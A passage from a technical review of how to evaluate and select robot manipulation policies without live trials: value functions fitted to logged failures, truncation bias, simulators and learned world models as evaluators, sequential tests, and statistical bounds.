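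### Missing failures and unfamiliar actions

When Deng and colleagues fitted to demonstrations alone, the errors were five to ten times as large. The table's "assuming no failures" column shows how large the error would be if the timing of successes were right but every attempt were counted as a success. On three of the four suites, fitting to demonstrations alone gave errors about that large.

Cowling's arm that never left its rest pose shows why a value function needs failed trials as well as demonstrations. In demonstrations, the operator's opening pause is always followed by movement and then success, so a value function fitted to them gives waiting a high value. Only trials in which an arm waited until time ran out can correct this. Learned world models also need failed trials. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, a 2025 study of surgical robots, a model trained only on successful trials often predicted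 successes that did not happen.

The second failure occurs when a candidate takes actions that don't appear in the logged trials. Deng and colleagues added a policy that moved at random and never succeeded. On the Spatial suite, RoboFQE estimated its return at 0.18 to 0.25, about the same as for the trained policies, and the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.54. In some suites, the random policy's estimates exceeded those of trained checkpoints, so picking the highest estimate could select a policy that never works.

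Good image features do not prevent this. DINOv3 was much more accurate than a network trained from scratch, but *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) found that errors grew substantially during repeated fitting, even with pretrained features and fairly mild differences between the logged and target behaviour. Yang and colleagues reduce overestimates by fitting several value functions and using the lowest prediction. In one check, deliberate shaking of the arm scored lower than precise insertion. They used these values to improve a policy and did not test whether using the lowest prediction ranks finished policies better.

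### Trials that run out of time

A failure label can also be misleading. Suppose an arm drops a ball after 25 seconds and is reaching for it again when a 30-second limit ends the trial. The log gives this trial the same label as one in which the arm knocked the ball off the table. A value function fitted to the label assigns a low value to reaching for the ball, and repeated fitting carries that value back to earlier steps. RoboFQE does not correct for this *truncation bias*, because it sets the target to zero at the last step of every failed trial.

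Whether the label is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task must be finished within 30 seconds, running out of time is a real failure, and the value function should take the remaining time as an input. If the limit is only a convenience, the target at the cut-off should be the predicted value of continuing.

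Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, base the correction on successes seen elsewhere in the log. "Liveness" is a term from control theory for whether a system ever reaches a goal. Their values run from −1 at success to +1 for never succeeding, so lower is better. With *l*(*s*) = −1 if state *s* completes the task and +1 otherwise, the basic formula is

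*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{*l*(*s*), *V*(*s*′)}.

A state *k* steps before success gets the value 1 − 2γ^*k*. With γ = 0.993, that is −0.86 at ten steps and 0.01 at 100, so the value can be converted back into an estimated number of steps. The method applies the formula in two stages:

1. Fit values to the successful trials only. Any state that did not lead to an observed success keeps the value +1.
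2. Put these values in place of *l*(*s*) and fit again to all the trials, including those that timed out.

For example, suppose the arm lifts a bowl and then drops it in a trial that times out. With the basic formula alone, every step of that trial has a value of +1. But if the moment when the arm lifts the bowl resembles one 50 steps before success in another trial, the first stage gives that moment a value of −0.41. The second stage keeps this lower, better value and passes it backwards, so a moment ten steps earlier gets −0.30. Camera images never repeat exactly, so the network determines which moments count as alike.

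Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real arm that a person steered to fold cloth. The first figure in each cell below is the share of frames leading up to a success where the method predicted few enough steps. The second is the share of frames in timed-out trials where it predicted more steps than the task normally takes.

| Task | Two stages | Basic formula only | Direct fit to outcomes |
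|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a bowl on a plate | 98%, 92% | 84%, 98% | 70%, 99.9% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 73%, 89% | 63%, 92% | 56%, 93% |
| Folding a cloth | 64%, 92% | 30%, 97% | 20%, 99% |

The second stage raised the average of the two figures by 4, 3 and 15 points. It helped least with the nut, which was usually lost for good once dropped, and most with the cloth, where the operator often needed several tries. But neither figure tests the correction directly. That would require letting timed-out trials continue to see whether they succeed, which is possible in a simulator.

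A more basic limitation is that the method can't compare untested candidates, because the log must contain rollouts of each policy being evaluated. Its values are also a poor substitute for a success rate, because once a state has led to a success, later failures from that state can hardly worsen its value. Under the exact formula, a policy that succeeds half the time from a given start scores almost the same there as one that always succeeds, if their successes are equally fast.

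The correction would also overrate the trial in which Cowling's arm froze. An arm at rest looks the same whether it is about to start or will never move, so the correction would give the frozen trial a good value based on the successful ones. Recording *why* each trial ended is therefore safer. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, counts lost objects and safety stops as attempts that would never succeed, separately from attempts that were cut short.

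### When old trials are enough

All three methods need failures, while held-out scores can be computed from demonstrations alone:

| Method | Recorded trials | Required from the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error, RACE | Demonstrations or other successes | Predicted actions | Score for ranking |
| Off-policy classification | Successes and failures | Its own value function | Score for ranking |
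| RoboFQE | Successes and failures | Sampled actions, plus a network fitted for each candidate | Estimated return or success rate |
| Discounted liveness | Successes and timeouts | Its own rollouts | Estimated steps to success at each moment |

Someone must therefore have already run imperfect policies. This requirement is modest for a small robot arm but serious for a car, since each recorded failure may have been an accident. Even in robotics, the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that most data sets contain mainly successful demonstrations, and that researchers often discard failed trials or label them only coarsely.

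Past evaluations are an obvious source. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) provides 3,118 labelled rollouts of seven imitation-trained policies on 12 tasks, along with the 50 demonstrations per task used to train the policies. About 73% of the rollouts failed. The logs for most tasks contain what RoboFQE requires, but all 270 attempts to clip a cable in place failed, so only the demonstrations show what a successful policy would do differently on that task.

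In these logs, an operator decided when to stop each failed trial, so the end of a recording does not mean that the task had become impossible. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful trials at the moment of completion but let failed ones continue. A network could learn to recognise failures by the idle movement at the end, so they recommend clipping the recordings or matching their lengths. Camera positions and object wear also differed between policies, so a network could recognise the policy instead of judging its actions.

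Old trials are most useful when the new candidate is a later checkpoint from the same training process, on the same robot and task. The block-stacking results suggest that they can also work for a different design trained on the same demonstrations. They are much less likely to be enough if the new policy grasps objects in a new way or works on a new task. Deng and colleagues did not show that RoboFQE can rank policies on tasks missing from the log.

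An evaluator can partly check coverage by running the candidate on the logged images and measuring how far its actions are from those recorded in similar situations. The random policy would fail this check. A candidate could still pass and then drift into situations that no earlier policy reached, where the logs contain no real outcomes to compare with its actions or estimated value.

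## Simulators and learned world models as stand-ins for the robot

A simulator or learned world model responds to the candidate policy's own actions, so it can be used to test the policy in situations that no earlier policy reached and that logs of old trials therefore don't cover. Of the two policies with a 1% error rate, only the one that recovers from its mistakes would finish the task in a good simulator.

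The loop also introduces a new kind of error. If the surrogate responds differently from the real setting, the candidate receives observations it would never get on the robot, and acting on them takes it further from what would really have happened. Conventional simulators compute motion from the laws of physics and then render the scene, and the rendering tends to be their least accurate part. Learned world models generate realistic images, but the objects in them may not behave like real ones.

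### Matching the arm and the image

Li and colleagues call their simulated versions of two common robot set-ups SIMPLER. When they tune the simulated arm to follow recorded demonstrations, they minimise this loss:

loss = (1/*T*) Σ (‖*x*_*t* − *x*′_*t*‖ + θ_*t*/2).

Here *x*_*t* and *x*′_*t* are the real and simulated positions of the gripper at step *t*, and θ_*t* is the angle between its real and simulated orientations. The tuned settings are the stiffness and damping of the joints. On a task of picking up a drink can, the best settings gave a loss of 0.131 and an MMRV (average misranked gap) of 0.031. Poor settings, with a loss of 0.432, raised the MMRV to 0.100.

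Li and colleagues make the simulated image match the real one by pasting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects, copying real textures onto the objects, and adjusting the arm's colours. Matching only part of the image can be worse than matching none of it. For three policies that opened and closed drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.142 when the background and drawer matched but the arm did not, and 0.050 when everything matched. Even then, simulated success rates differed from real ones by 14 percentage points on average.

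Some policies are sensitive to visual details such as the arm's colour. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. The weakness also appeared on the real robot. When Li and colleagues wrapped the arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of another policy they tested.

The main comparison with held-out action error uses six policies and three tasks. The middle columns give Pearson correlations with real-world success, where +1 is best.

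| Score | Picking up a can | Moving one object near another | Drawers | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out action error | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER, randomised images | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER, matched images | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The gap between 0.924 and 0.308 is large, but it comes from only six policies. At this sample size, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation is roughly 0.45 to 0.99 at 0.924 and −0.67 to 0.90 at 0.308. Averaging over three tasks narrows these intervals only a little, because the same policies appear in each task. Three of the six are checkpoints of one policy, taken at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end, and these should be easy to rank in a simulator. The others include different designs, and held-out error is least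 reliable for comparing designs.

SIMPLER covers mostly rigid objects. Its pasted background works only if the camera stays still, so SIMPLER cannot evaluate the many current policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist.

### Simulators built from video scans

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the camera restriction by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions. Someone films the scene for two to five minutes, and software converts the video into many small coloured discs that a computer can draw from any angle, including the wrist camera's. A generative model builds the movable objects from a few photographs, and an ordinary physics engine computes how everything moves. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

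Even these scenes did not produce reliable policy rankings at first. Experiments that combined a real arm's movements with simulated images showed that small visual differences, such as missing shadows, caused most of the unreliability. Jain and colleagues therefore train every candidate for another 1,000 steps on its original data mixed with about 350 simulated demonstrations. These demonstrations come from 15 other scenes, so the policy gets used to simulated images without training on the test scenes.

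After this extra training, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 across six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. Because the comparison used only four policies, an unrelated score would reach 0.81 about one time in ten. Any single scene is therefore weak evidence, but luck is unlikely to explain all six. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a large comparison of policies on real robots.

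The off-the-shelf simulator LIBERO did much worse. After training on its demonstrations, nearly all the policies scored 90 to 95% in it, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. A simulator can therefore be useful for research on learning methods but useless for choosing a policy for a particular robot.

The extra training in PolaRiS complicates choosing among checkpoints, because the policy tested in the simulator is no longer the one that would run on the robot. Jain and colleagues found that too much of this training reduced agreement with real results. They compared finished policies of different designs, but the same extra training might shrink the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.

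Simulators also lose value if developers tune their policies to them. To prevent this, a newer 44-task benchmark described in the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) keeps its training and test scenes separate and randomly varies the test scenes. The report gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data.

### Predicting the next image

A *world model* learns from recorded video what tends to follow each action, so nobody has to build a simulated scene or measure friction. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the system now called WorldGym.

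1. Start with a real image of the scene and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate".
2. Give both to the candidate policy, which chooses one or more actions.
3. Give the actions and recent images to the world model, which generates the images that should follow.
4. Return the generated images to the policy as if they came from its camera, and repeat from step 2.
5. When time runs out, judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded. The estimated success rate is the share of successful videos.

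This differs from NAVSIM's driving test, in which the policy never receives a new image.

A world model has no list of object positions to check, so the judge in step 5 must work from images. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model. On videos with known outcomes, it recognised 95% of successes in a simulator and 81% on a real robot, and it seldom labelled a failure as a success. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes taking a majority vote of five such judgments. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeated WorldGym's test with newer models, the judge receives only the first, middle and last images of a 40-image rollout. It could easily miss a cup that the arm knocked over and hid from view between those images.

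A world model's errors accumulate because each image it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. The same feedback makes a cloned policy drift, so both the policy and its evaluator drift during a test. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes world models good evaluators, chained 20 to 30 generated segments to make one complete attempt. If each segment had a 2% chance of deforming or losing an important object, about 40% of 25-segment attempts would go wrong for that reason alone.

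In *dWorldEval*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured drift by giving a world model a series of actions followed by the same actions in reverse. The last image should match the first. Their own model's error rose from 0.130 for five groups of actions to 0.243 for 20. When they removed the model's memory of earlier images, its error reached 0.411, and the correlation with true success on LIBERO fell from 0.910 to 0.786.

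They found that drift mostly makes good attempts look like failures, since the robot cannot finish a task with an object that has melted or vanished. This lowers the policies' estimated success rates but need not change their ranking if it affects them all equally.

### Agreement with real robots

World models have ranked policies well in several comparisons. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its world model's estimates and real performance. The model takes features from inside the policy's network instead of the policy's raw actions. Two of the researchers later built dWorldEval, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.918 with success on a real two-armed robot. On LIBERO, dWorldEval's estimates also rose and fell with the performance of successive checkpoints from one training run, including some late declines. Developers most often need to choose among checkpoints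 like these, though the true results in this test came from a simulator.

The highest correlation is from *RoboWorld* (2026), which reports a Pearson coefficient of 0.989 with the RoboArena results, based on 4,186 generated rollouts. The conference version, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, gives the number of policies as eight. Even with only eight policies, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.94. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 for the company's own video model, also with eight policies and starting images from RoboArena. People rather than a model scored Runway's rollouts.

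Seven months before *RoboWorld*, Jain and colleagues tested an open world model called Ctrl-World on the same type of robot and found that it clearly misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. In its predictions, objects often changed implausibly when the gripper touched them. World models may have improved since then, but the tests also differed. An average over a leaderboard can hide errors in individual scenes, and those errors matter to someone choosing a policy for one kitchen.

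Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They ran eight policy checkpoints in the model, starting from 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. The simulated success rates ranked the checkpoints accurately but were lower than the real ones. Each rollout lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the outcomes. The known errors mostly involve contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

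They also edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, then recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best checkpoint, the model correctly predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would reduce performance most and that nearby toys would reduce it least. The correlation was 0.86 across only four kinds of change.

The same technique can test a policy for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy reached for it and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. Both happened again when they recreated the scenes with props and a real robot. Such tests are a good way to find reasons to reject a policy before a live test, but they are much weaker grounds for approving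 one, because the study gives examples and does not estimate how many hazards the model would miss.

### When a bad action succeeds

The most dangerous error a world model can make is to predict success where the real robot would fail. Suppose nearly all the training videos show successful grasps. The model learns that when the gripper closes near a ball and rises, the ball rises too. If a candidate policy closes the gripper two centimetres to one side of the ball and misses, the most similar training videos still show successful grasps, so the model may generate a video in which the ball rises anyway.

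Let *p* be a policy's true success rate, *m* the share of its successes that the model turns into failures, and *f* the share of its failures that the model turns into successes. The estimated success rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose that, for every candidate, the evaluation counts 30% of real successes as failures (*m* = 0.3) and 5% of real failures as successes (*f* = 0.05). A policy that succeeds 80% of the time on the robot then appears to succeed 57% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 31% of the time. Both estimates are too low, but they rank the policies correctly. If the weaker policy moves in ways that are rare in the training videos, so that its *f* is 0.6, its estimate rises to 64%, above the better policy's 57%.

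Quevedo and colleagues tested for this by adding random noise to the actions of OpenVLA, a policy whose rollouts were part of the world model's training data. They knew the true success rates because the tasks came from the LIBERO simulator. In the table, the unaltered policy's figures are averages over four groups of tasks. The last column gives the smallest share of failures that the system must have counted as successes to produce the estimate.

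| Policy | True success | Success in the world model | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 67% | 42% | – |
| Noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% | at least 45% |
| Noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% | at least 23% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% | at least 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the ranking of policies, but this holds only for the three noisy policies and fails when the unaltered one is included. Picking the policy with the highest estimate would then mean choosing one that succeeds 9% of the time over one that succeeds 67%, a selection regret of 58 points. The estimates for the noisy policies are uncertain by about 15 points, so the exact order could be due to chance. Even so, the method's estimates for these two policies are roughly equal, so they can't be used to choose between them.

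The least noisy policy produced the most false successes. The model seems most prone to false successes when actions are almost right, while wild movements look wrong even in a generated video. This is a problem for policy selection because most real candidates will be almost right.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested several world models by replaying the actions of failed rollouts and comparing the generated video with what really happened. They measured the error in the changes between images because most of each image is a stationary table.

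| World model | Error on successful rollouts | Error on failed rollouts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldEval | 0.423 | 0.701 | 66% |
| WorldGym | 0.347 | 0.650 | 87% |
| Ctrl-World | 0.334 | 0.416 | 25% |
| dWorldEval | 0.315 | 0.352 | 12% |

In one example, WorldGym rendered a missed grasp as a successful pickup. An ordinary measure of image similarity did not reveal this error, as it gave WorldGym and dWorldEval nearly the same score (0.218 and 0.215). Ma and colleagues likewise found that evaluation depends more on how faithfully a world model follows the robot's actions over a long rollout than on how realistic its images are.

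The over-optimistic surgical-robot model in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* was trained only on successes, so the obvious remedy is to train on failures as well. Ma and colleagues drew about half of their 2,989 recordings from policy rollouts that included failures. The LIBERO training data for dWorldEval combined 5,500 expert demonstrations with 1,000 failed rollouts.

Including failures in the training data is evidently not enough, because all four models in the table had the same training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues blame the design of the other three, which are video generators that receive the robot's actions as a side input. They argue that what these models learned from ordinary video overrides the actions. Their own model, dWorldEval, treats actions and pieces of images as parts of a single sequence. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too. The paper also describes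 dWorldEval as trained from scratch on robot data, while its appendix lists an existing eight-billion-parameter model as the starting point. And because all four models were trained on failures, we cannot tell from the comparison how much the failures helped.

Models that reproduced failures inaccurately could sometimes still rank checkpoints well. On LIBERO checkpoints seen through one camera, the worst of the four models had a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.039, compared with 0.013 for dWorldEval. Those checkpoints all came from one policy and probably failed in similar ways. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or benefits from a flaw in the generated video.

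An evaluator can check for some of this without moving the robot. They can replay the actions from logged failures in the world model and count how many it wrongly predicts as successes. They can also swap in actions from unrelated recordings. If the generated arm still completes the task, the model's predictions don't depend on the actions. Both checks use old recordings, so they may miss new kinds of failure in a new candidate policy. A person can add failures to the recordings by steering the arm to miss on purpose. This is safer than running an untested policy, but deliberate misses may not resemble a policy's own mistakes.

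### Choosing the world model

Training a world model also yields many versions to choose from. For language-model agents, held-out loss did not show which learned environment gave accurate estimates. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) looked for a better measure in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game.

Researchers trained world models on recordings of people playing a game and used them for planning. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model, carries out the beginning of the most promising one in the game, and then plans again. Planning worked well with some world models, but performance collapsed with others, even when the training data and settings were identical.

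The proposed measure, the *reward observability fraction*, is based on the list of numbers the model uses to summarise the game so far. New observations can correct these numbers only where changing them would change what the model expects to observe next. The fraction measures how much of the predicted reward's sensitivity to the numbers lies in this correctable part. A low value seems to be a bad sign, because the model could be wrong about the reward without anything in the data revealing it.

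The fraction did not predict which runs would collapse. It is also flawed because rescaling the model's internal numbers changes it without changing the model's predictions. Smolyanskiy and Shock then screened 108 summaries computed from the models and logged data. They used a permutation test to rule out lucky matches, shuffling the results among the runs to see how good a match chance can produce. None of the 108 passed, and the most promising one failed on new training runs. They conclude that predicting collapse from the model and logged data alone is still an open problem.

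A world model that fails at planning might still rank policies well, because planning is more sensitive to the model's errors. A planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, including those that score well only because the model is wrong, whereas a finished policy acts without regard to the model's errors. But picking the highest-scoring of several hundred policies is a mild version of the same search, and it also favours policies that the errors happen to help.

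## What avoiding live tests costs, and how few may suffice

A live test can cause damage, but a bad policy chosen without one can keep causing damage for as long as it runs. Whether a test is worth its risk therefore depends largely on how long the policy will be deployed.

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose one policy for a robot arm succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, and nobody knows which is which. A standard fixed-size comparison needs

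*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

trials of each policy. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gap. Suppose also that one failure in five damages something. The better policy then does damage in 4% of runs and the worse one in 6%, an average of 5%, so the 580 trials cause about 29 incidents.

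An evaluator who skips the test and tosses a coin picks the worse policy half the time. The worse policy causes two more incidents per 100 runs, so tossing a coin adds one incident per 100 runs on average. The test becomes worthwhile after about 2,900 runs, or about a month for an arm that does 100 runs a day.

A smaller test may be enough, because choosing a policy takes less evidence than proving that it is better. An evaluator who deploys whichever policy did better in the test will choose the better one about 77% of the time after 20 trials of each, 95% after 100 and 99.7% after 290. The table adds the expected incidents during the test to the extra incidents expected from sometimes deploying the worse policy.

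| How the evaluator chooses | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Offline score that is right 80% of the time | 0.4 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 20 trials of each policy | 2.5 | 6.6 | 48 | 464 |
| 100 trials of each policy | 10 | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| 290 trials of each policy | 29 | 29 | 30 | 34 |

For 1,000 runs, a fairly good offline score is a better way to choose than any of the three tests. For 10,000 runs, 100 trials of each policy work best, and the full 290 are worth running only for the longest deployment. But the 80% in the second row is an assumption, and an evaluator without live results seldom knows how often the offline score is right.

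The number of trials needed also depends on the gap between the policies' success rates. Telling a 78% policy from an 80% one takes about 6,500 trials of each, which is rarely worthwhile because choosing the wrong one makes so little difference. Large gaps take very few trials. On Cowling's ball-picking arm, five trials of each would have put the best policy, which succeeded 88% of the time, ahead of the one with the lowest held-out error, which succeeded 10% of the time, in more than 99% of comparisons. Live tests therefore need the fewest trials where an offline score has gone badly wrong.

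### Testing only the promising candidates

An offline score can reduce the number of candidates before any of them runs. In simulation, Kim and colleagues' score ranked the best of 12 checkpoints in the top three in 75% of training runs. If 5% of trials cause damage, running 20 trials of each of those three would cause about three incidents, compared with 12 for all 12 checkpoints. Shortlisting also tends to remove the worst policies, which are probably the most dangerous to run. However, a good policy with a poor offline score will never be tested.

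In *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021), Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping every candidate policy available and deciding after each trial which one to run next.

1. Estimate every candidate's return from logged data, using fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).
2. Measure the average distance *d* between the actions that two candidates choose for the same logged observations. Assume that their returns have a correlation of exp(−*d*/*l*), where *l* is a fitted scale.
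3. Combine the offline estimates with the live results so far. A result for one policy also shifts the estimates for similar ones.
4. Run the policy with the highest *m* + √(β*v*), where *m* is its current estimated return, *v* is the variance of that estimate, and β sets how strongly the rule favours uncertain policies.
5. When the trials run out, deploy the policy with the highest *m*.

In step 3, the offline estimate counts as a certain number of live trials. Suppose it counts as four trials and predicts a 70% success rate, but the policy succeeds in only one of four live trials. Before any adjustment for similar policies, the combined estimate is (4 × 0.7 + 1)/8, or about 48%.

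On four simulated manipulation tasks with 200 candidates each, this method cut regret to less than half that of FQE alone within 100 trials. Giving every policy the same number of trials, without offline estimates, did worse than FQE with no trials. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference to the active method, because a trial of one policy also informs the estimates for similar policies.

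On a real arm that stacked objects, it overtook FQE in fewer than 200 evaluations. Each evaluation consisted of five stacking attempts, so it may still have needed many hundreds of attempts. In a smaller experiment, Konyushkova and colleagues used existing results for 36 policies to predict the returns of 69 checkpoints from one training run, then tested only the five most promising. All five outperformed the previous best policy by about 2 to 5%.

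The method depends on reasonably good offline estimates. With some poor estimators, ignoring the estimates could have worked better. The method also does nothing to keep the trials safe, and step 4 is designed to try policies about which little is known. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller on the robot ends a dangerous run early. The resulting low return makes the method less likely to pick that policy again, but only after the policy has been tried once.

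More recent studies apply the same idea to related choices. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to choose which policy to train further before the next live evaluation, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses it to choose which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test within a limit of 100 trials.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

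A fixed-size test wastes trials when one policy is obviously better. But an evaluator can't simply stop as soon as the difference looks significant, because each extra check raises the risk of declaring a false winner. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, propose STEP, a *sequential test* that accounts for these repeated checks. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the 5% risk of a false winner evenly over them. Before the first trial, a computer works out which combinations of the two policies' success counts justify stopping at each point.

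They applied STEP to two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding policy. In 50 trials each, the checkpoints succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. The better checkpoint also had a 16% lower held-out action error, so choosing by that error would have been correct, but it would not have shown the size of the gap in success rates.

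Close comparisons still take many trials. Two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and no sequential test could distinguish them. If those were the true success rates, the evaluator would need to allow up to 500 trials of each policy. An undecided test does not mean that the policies are equally good.

Success labels also discard information, since a policy that completes 90% of a task gets the same label as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a sequential test that accepts partial credit. It maintains a number *X*, which starts at 1. After one trial of each policy, with scores *r*₁ for the new policy and *r*₀ for the old one (both from 0 to 1),

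*X* becomes *X* × (1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)).

The evaluator declares the new policy better if *X* reaches 20. The number ξ, chosen from 0 to 1 before the trial, acts like the stake in a bet. If the new policy is no better than the old one, *X* does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. With ξ = 0.5, a trial multiplies *X* by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds and halves it if only the old one does, so eight wins for the new policy without a loss are enough to reach 20.

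Snyder and colleagues replayed the results of an earlier study that compared two policies on five simulated and five real tasks:

| Setting | Runs in the fixed-size tests | STEP, success only | New test, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The 70% saving comes from the simulated tasks, and the saving on the real robot was 43%. Both percentages also depend on how many runs the fixed-size tests used, which was partly arbitrary. With partial credit, a policy that reliably does most of the job but drops the object at the end could score higher than one that completes the job more often.

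Comparing many policies is harder, because ten policies form 45 pairs. Splitting a 5% error risk equally would leave about 0.1% for each pair, which requires many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving more of the risk to pairs that a simulator or other prior information suggests are easy to separate. Once a pair is ranked, the method moves that pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs. A misleading simulator can waste trials, but it cannot raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit. The method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

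### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A simulator can also help to estimate each policy's success rate, even if its own estimates are too high or too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run many simulated trials and repeat a few of them on the robot. One version of their estimator is

success rate ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *f*_*j* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*_*i* − *f*_*i*).

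The corrected estimate is the simulated success rate over *N* starting positions plus the average of the real outcome *Y* minus the simulated outcome *f* over *n* other positions, each tried both on the robot and in the simulator. For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. From 50 other positions, it succeeds 35 times on the robot (70%) and 31 times in the simulator (62%). The simulator is 8 points too low on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 68%.

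The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes *from the same starting position*. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated outcomes by a coefficient chosen to minimise the variance, which becomes

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × (1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*)).

With 50 real trials and 1,000 simulated ones, the estimate is as precise as one from 219 real trials alone if ρ is 0.9, 94 if it is 0.7, and 55 if it is 0.3. Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on individual attempts, whereas simulator studies usually report the correlation between average success rates across policies. A simulator could rank every policy correctly but save no real trials here because it can't predict which attempts will fail.

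Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a real arm and objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It saved about 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, about 20% at 0.59, and none at about zero. Luo and colleagues had much better results with cars. For distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real samples and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real samples. But their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and its distances had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. For a walking robot the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator barely helped.

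Pairing trials also takes effort, because someone has to recreate each real scene in the simulator. *X4Val* (2026) reduces the variance without matched pairs. All of these methods estimate an average, and Luo and colleagues warn that an average may not capture rare but serious failures.

### Refusing to deploy without a guarantee

When no live trial is possible, an evaluator can at least refuse to deploy a policy unless a lower bound on its performance exceeds the performance of current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute such a bound from importance-weighted logs. If the method's assumptions hold, the bound exceeds the policy's true performance at most, say, 5% of the time.

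A simple bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, shows why the guarantee is often useless. For *n* runs, it is

average − *b*√(ln 20 / 2*n*),

where *b* is the largest value that one run can contribute. In live trials with a return of 0 or 1, *b* is 1, so 80 successes in 100 trials give a lower bound of 68%. In the earlier example of 1,000 demonstrations with 50 steps each, a matching demonstration has a weight of 194, so *b* is 194. The formula then subtracts 7.5 from a success rate that cannot exceed 1. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 5.6 million demonstrations.

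Thomas and colleagues cap large weights to limit their effect. Capping can only lower the estimate, so the result is still a valid lower bound. But the five or so demonstrations that match provide little information, whatever formula is used.

A strict evaluator will often refuse good policies, because a bound may fall below the required level only for lack of data. A policy whose bound is above that level may still be bad, because the bound allows for chance but not for hidden confounding or a badly estimated behaviour policy. The AI Clinician had the best lower bound of its 500 candidates, but its estimate was still implausible. An evaluator should also choose the policy on one part of the data and compute the bound on another, because the best bound among hundreds of candidates may be high only by chance.

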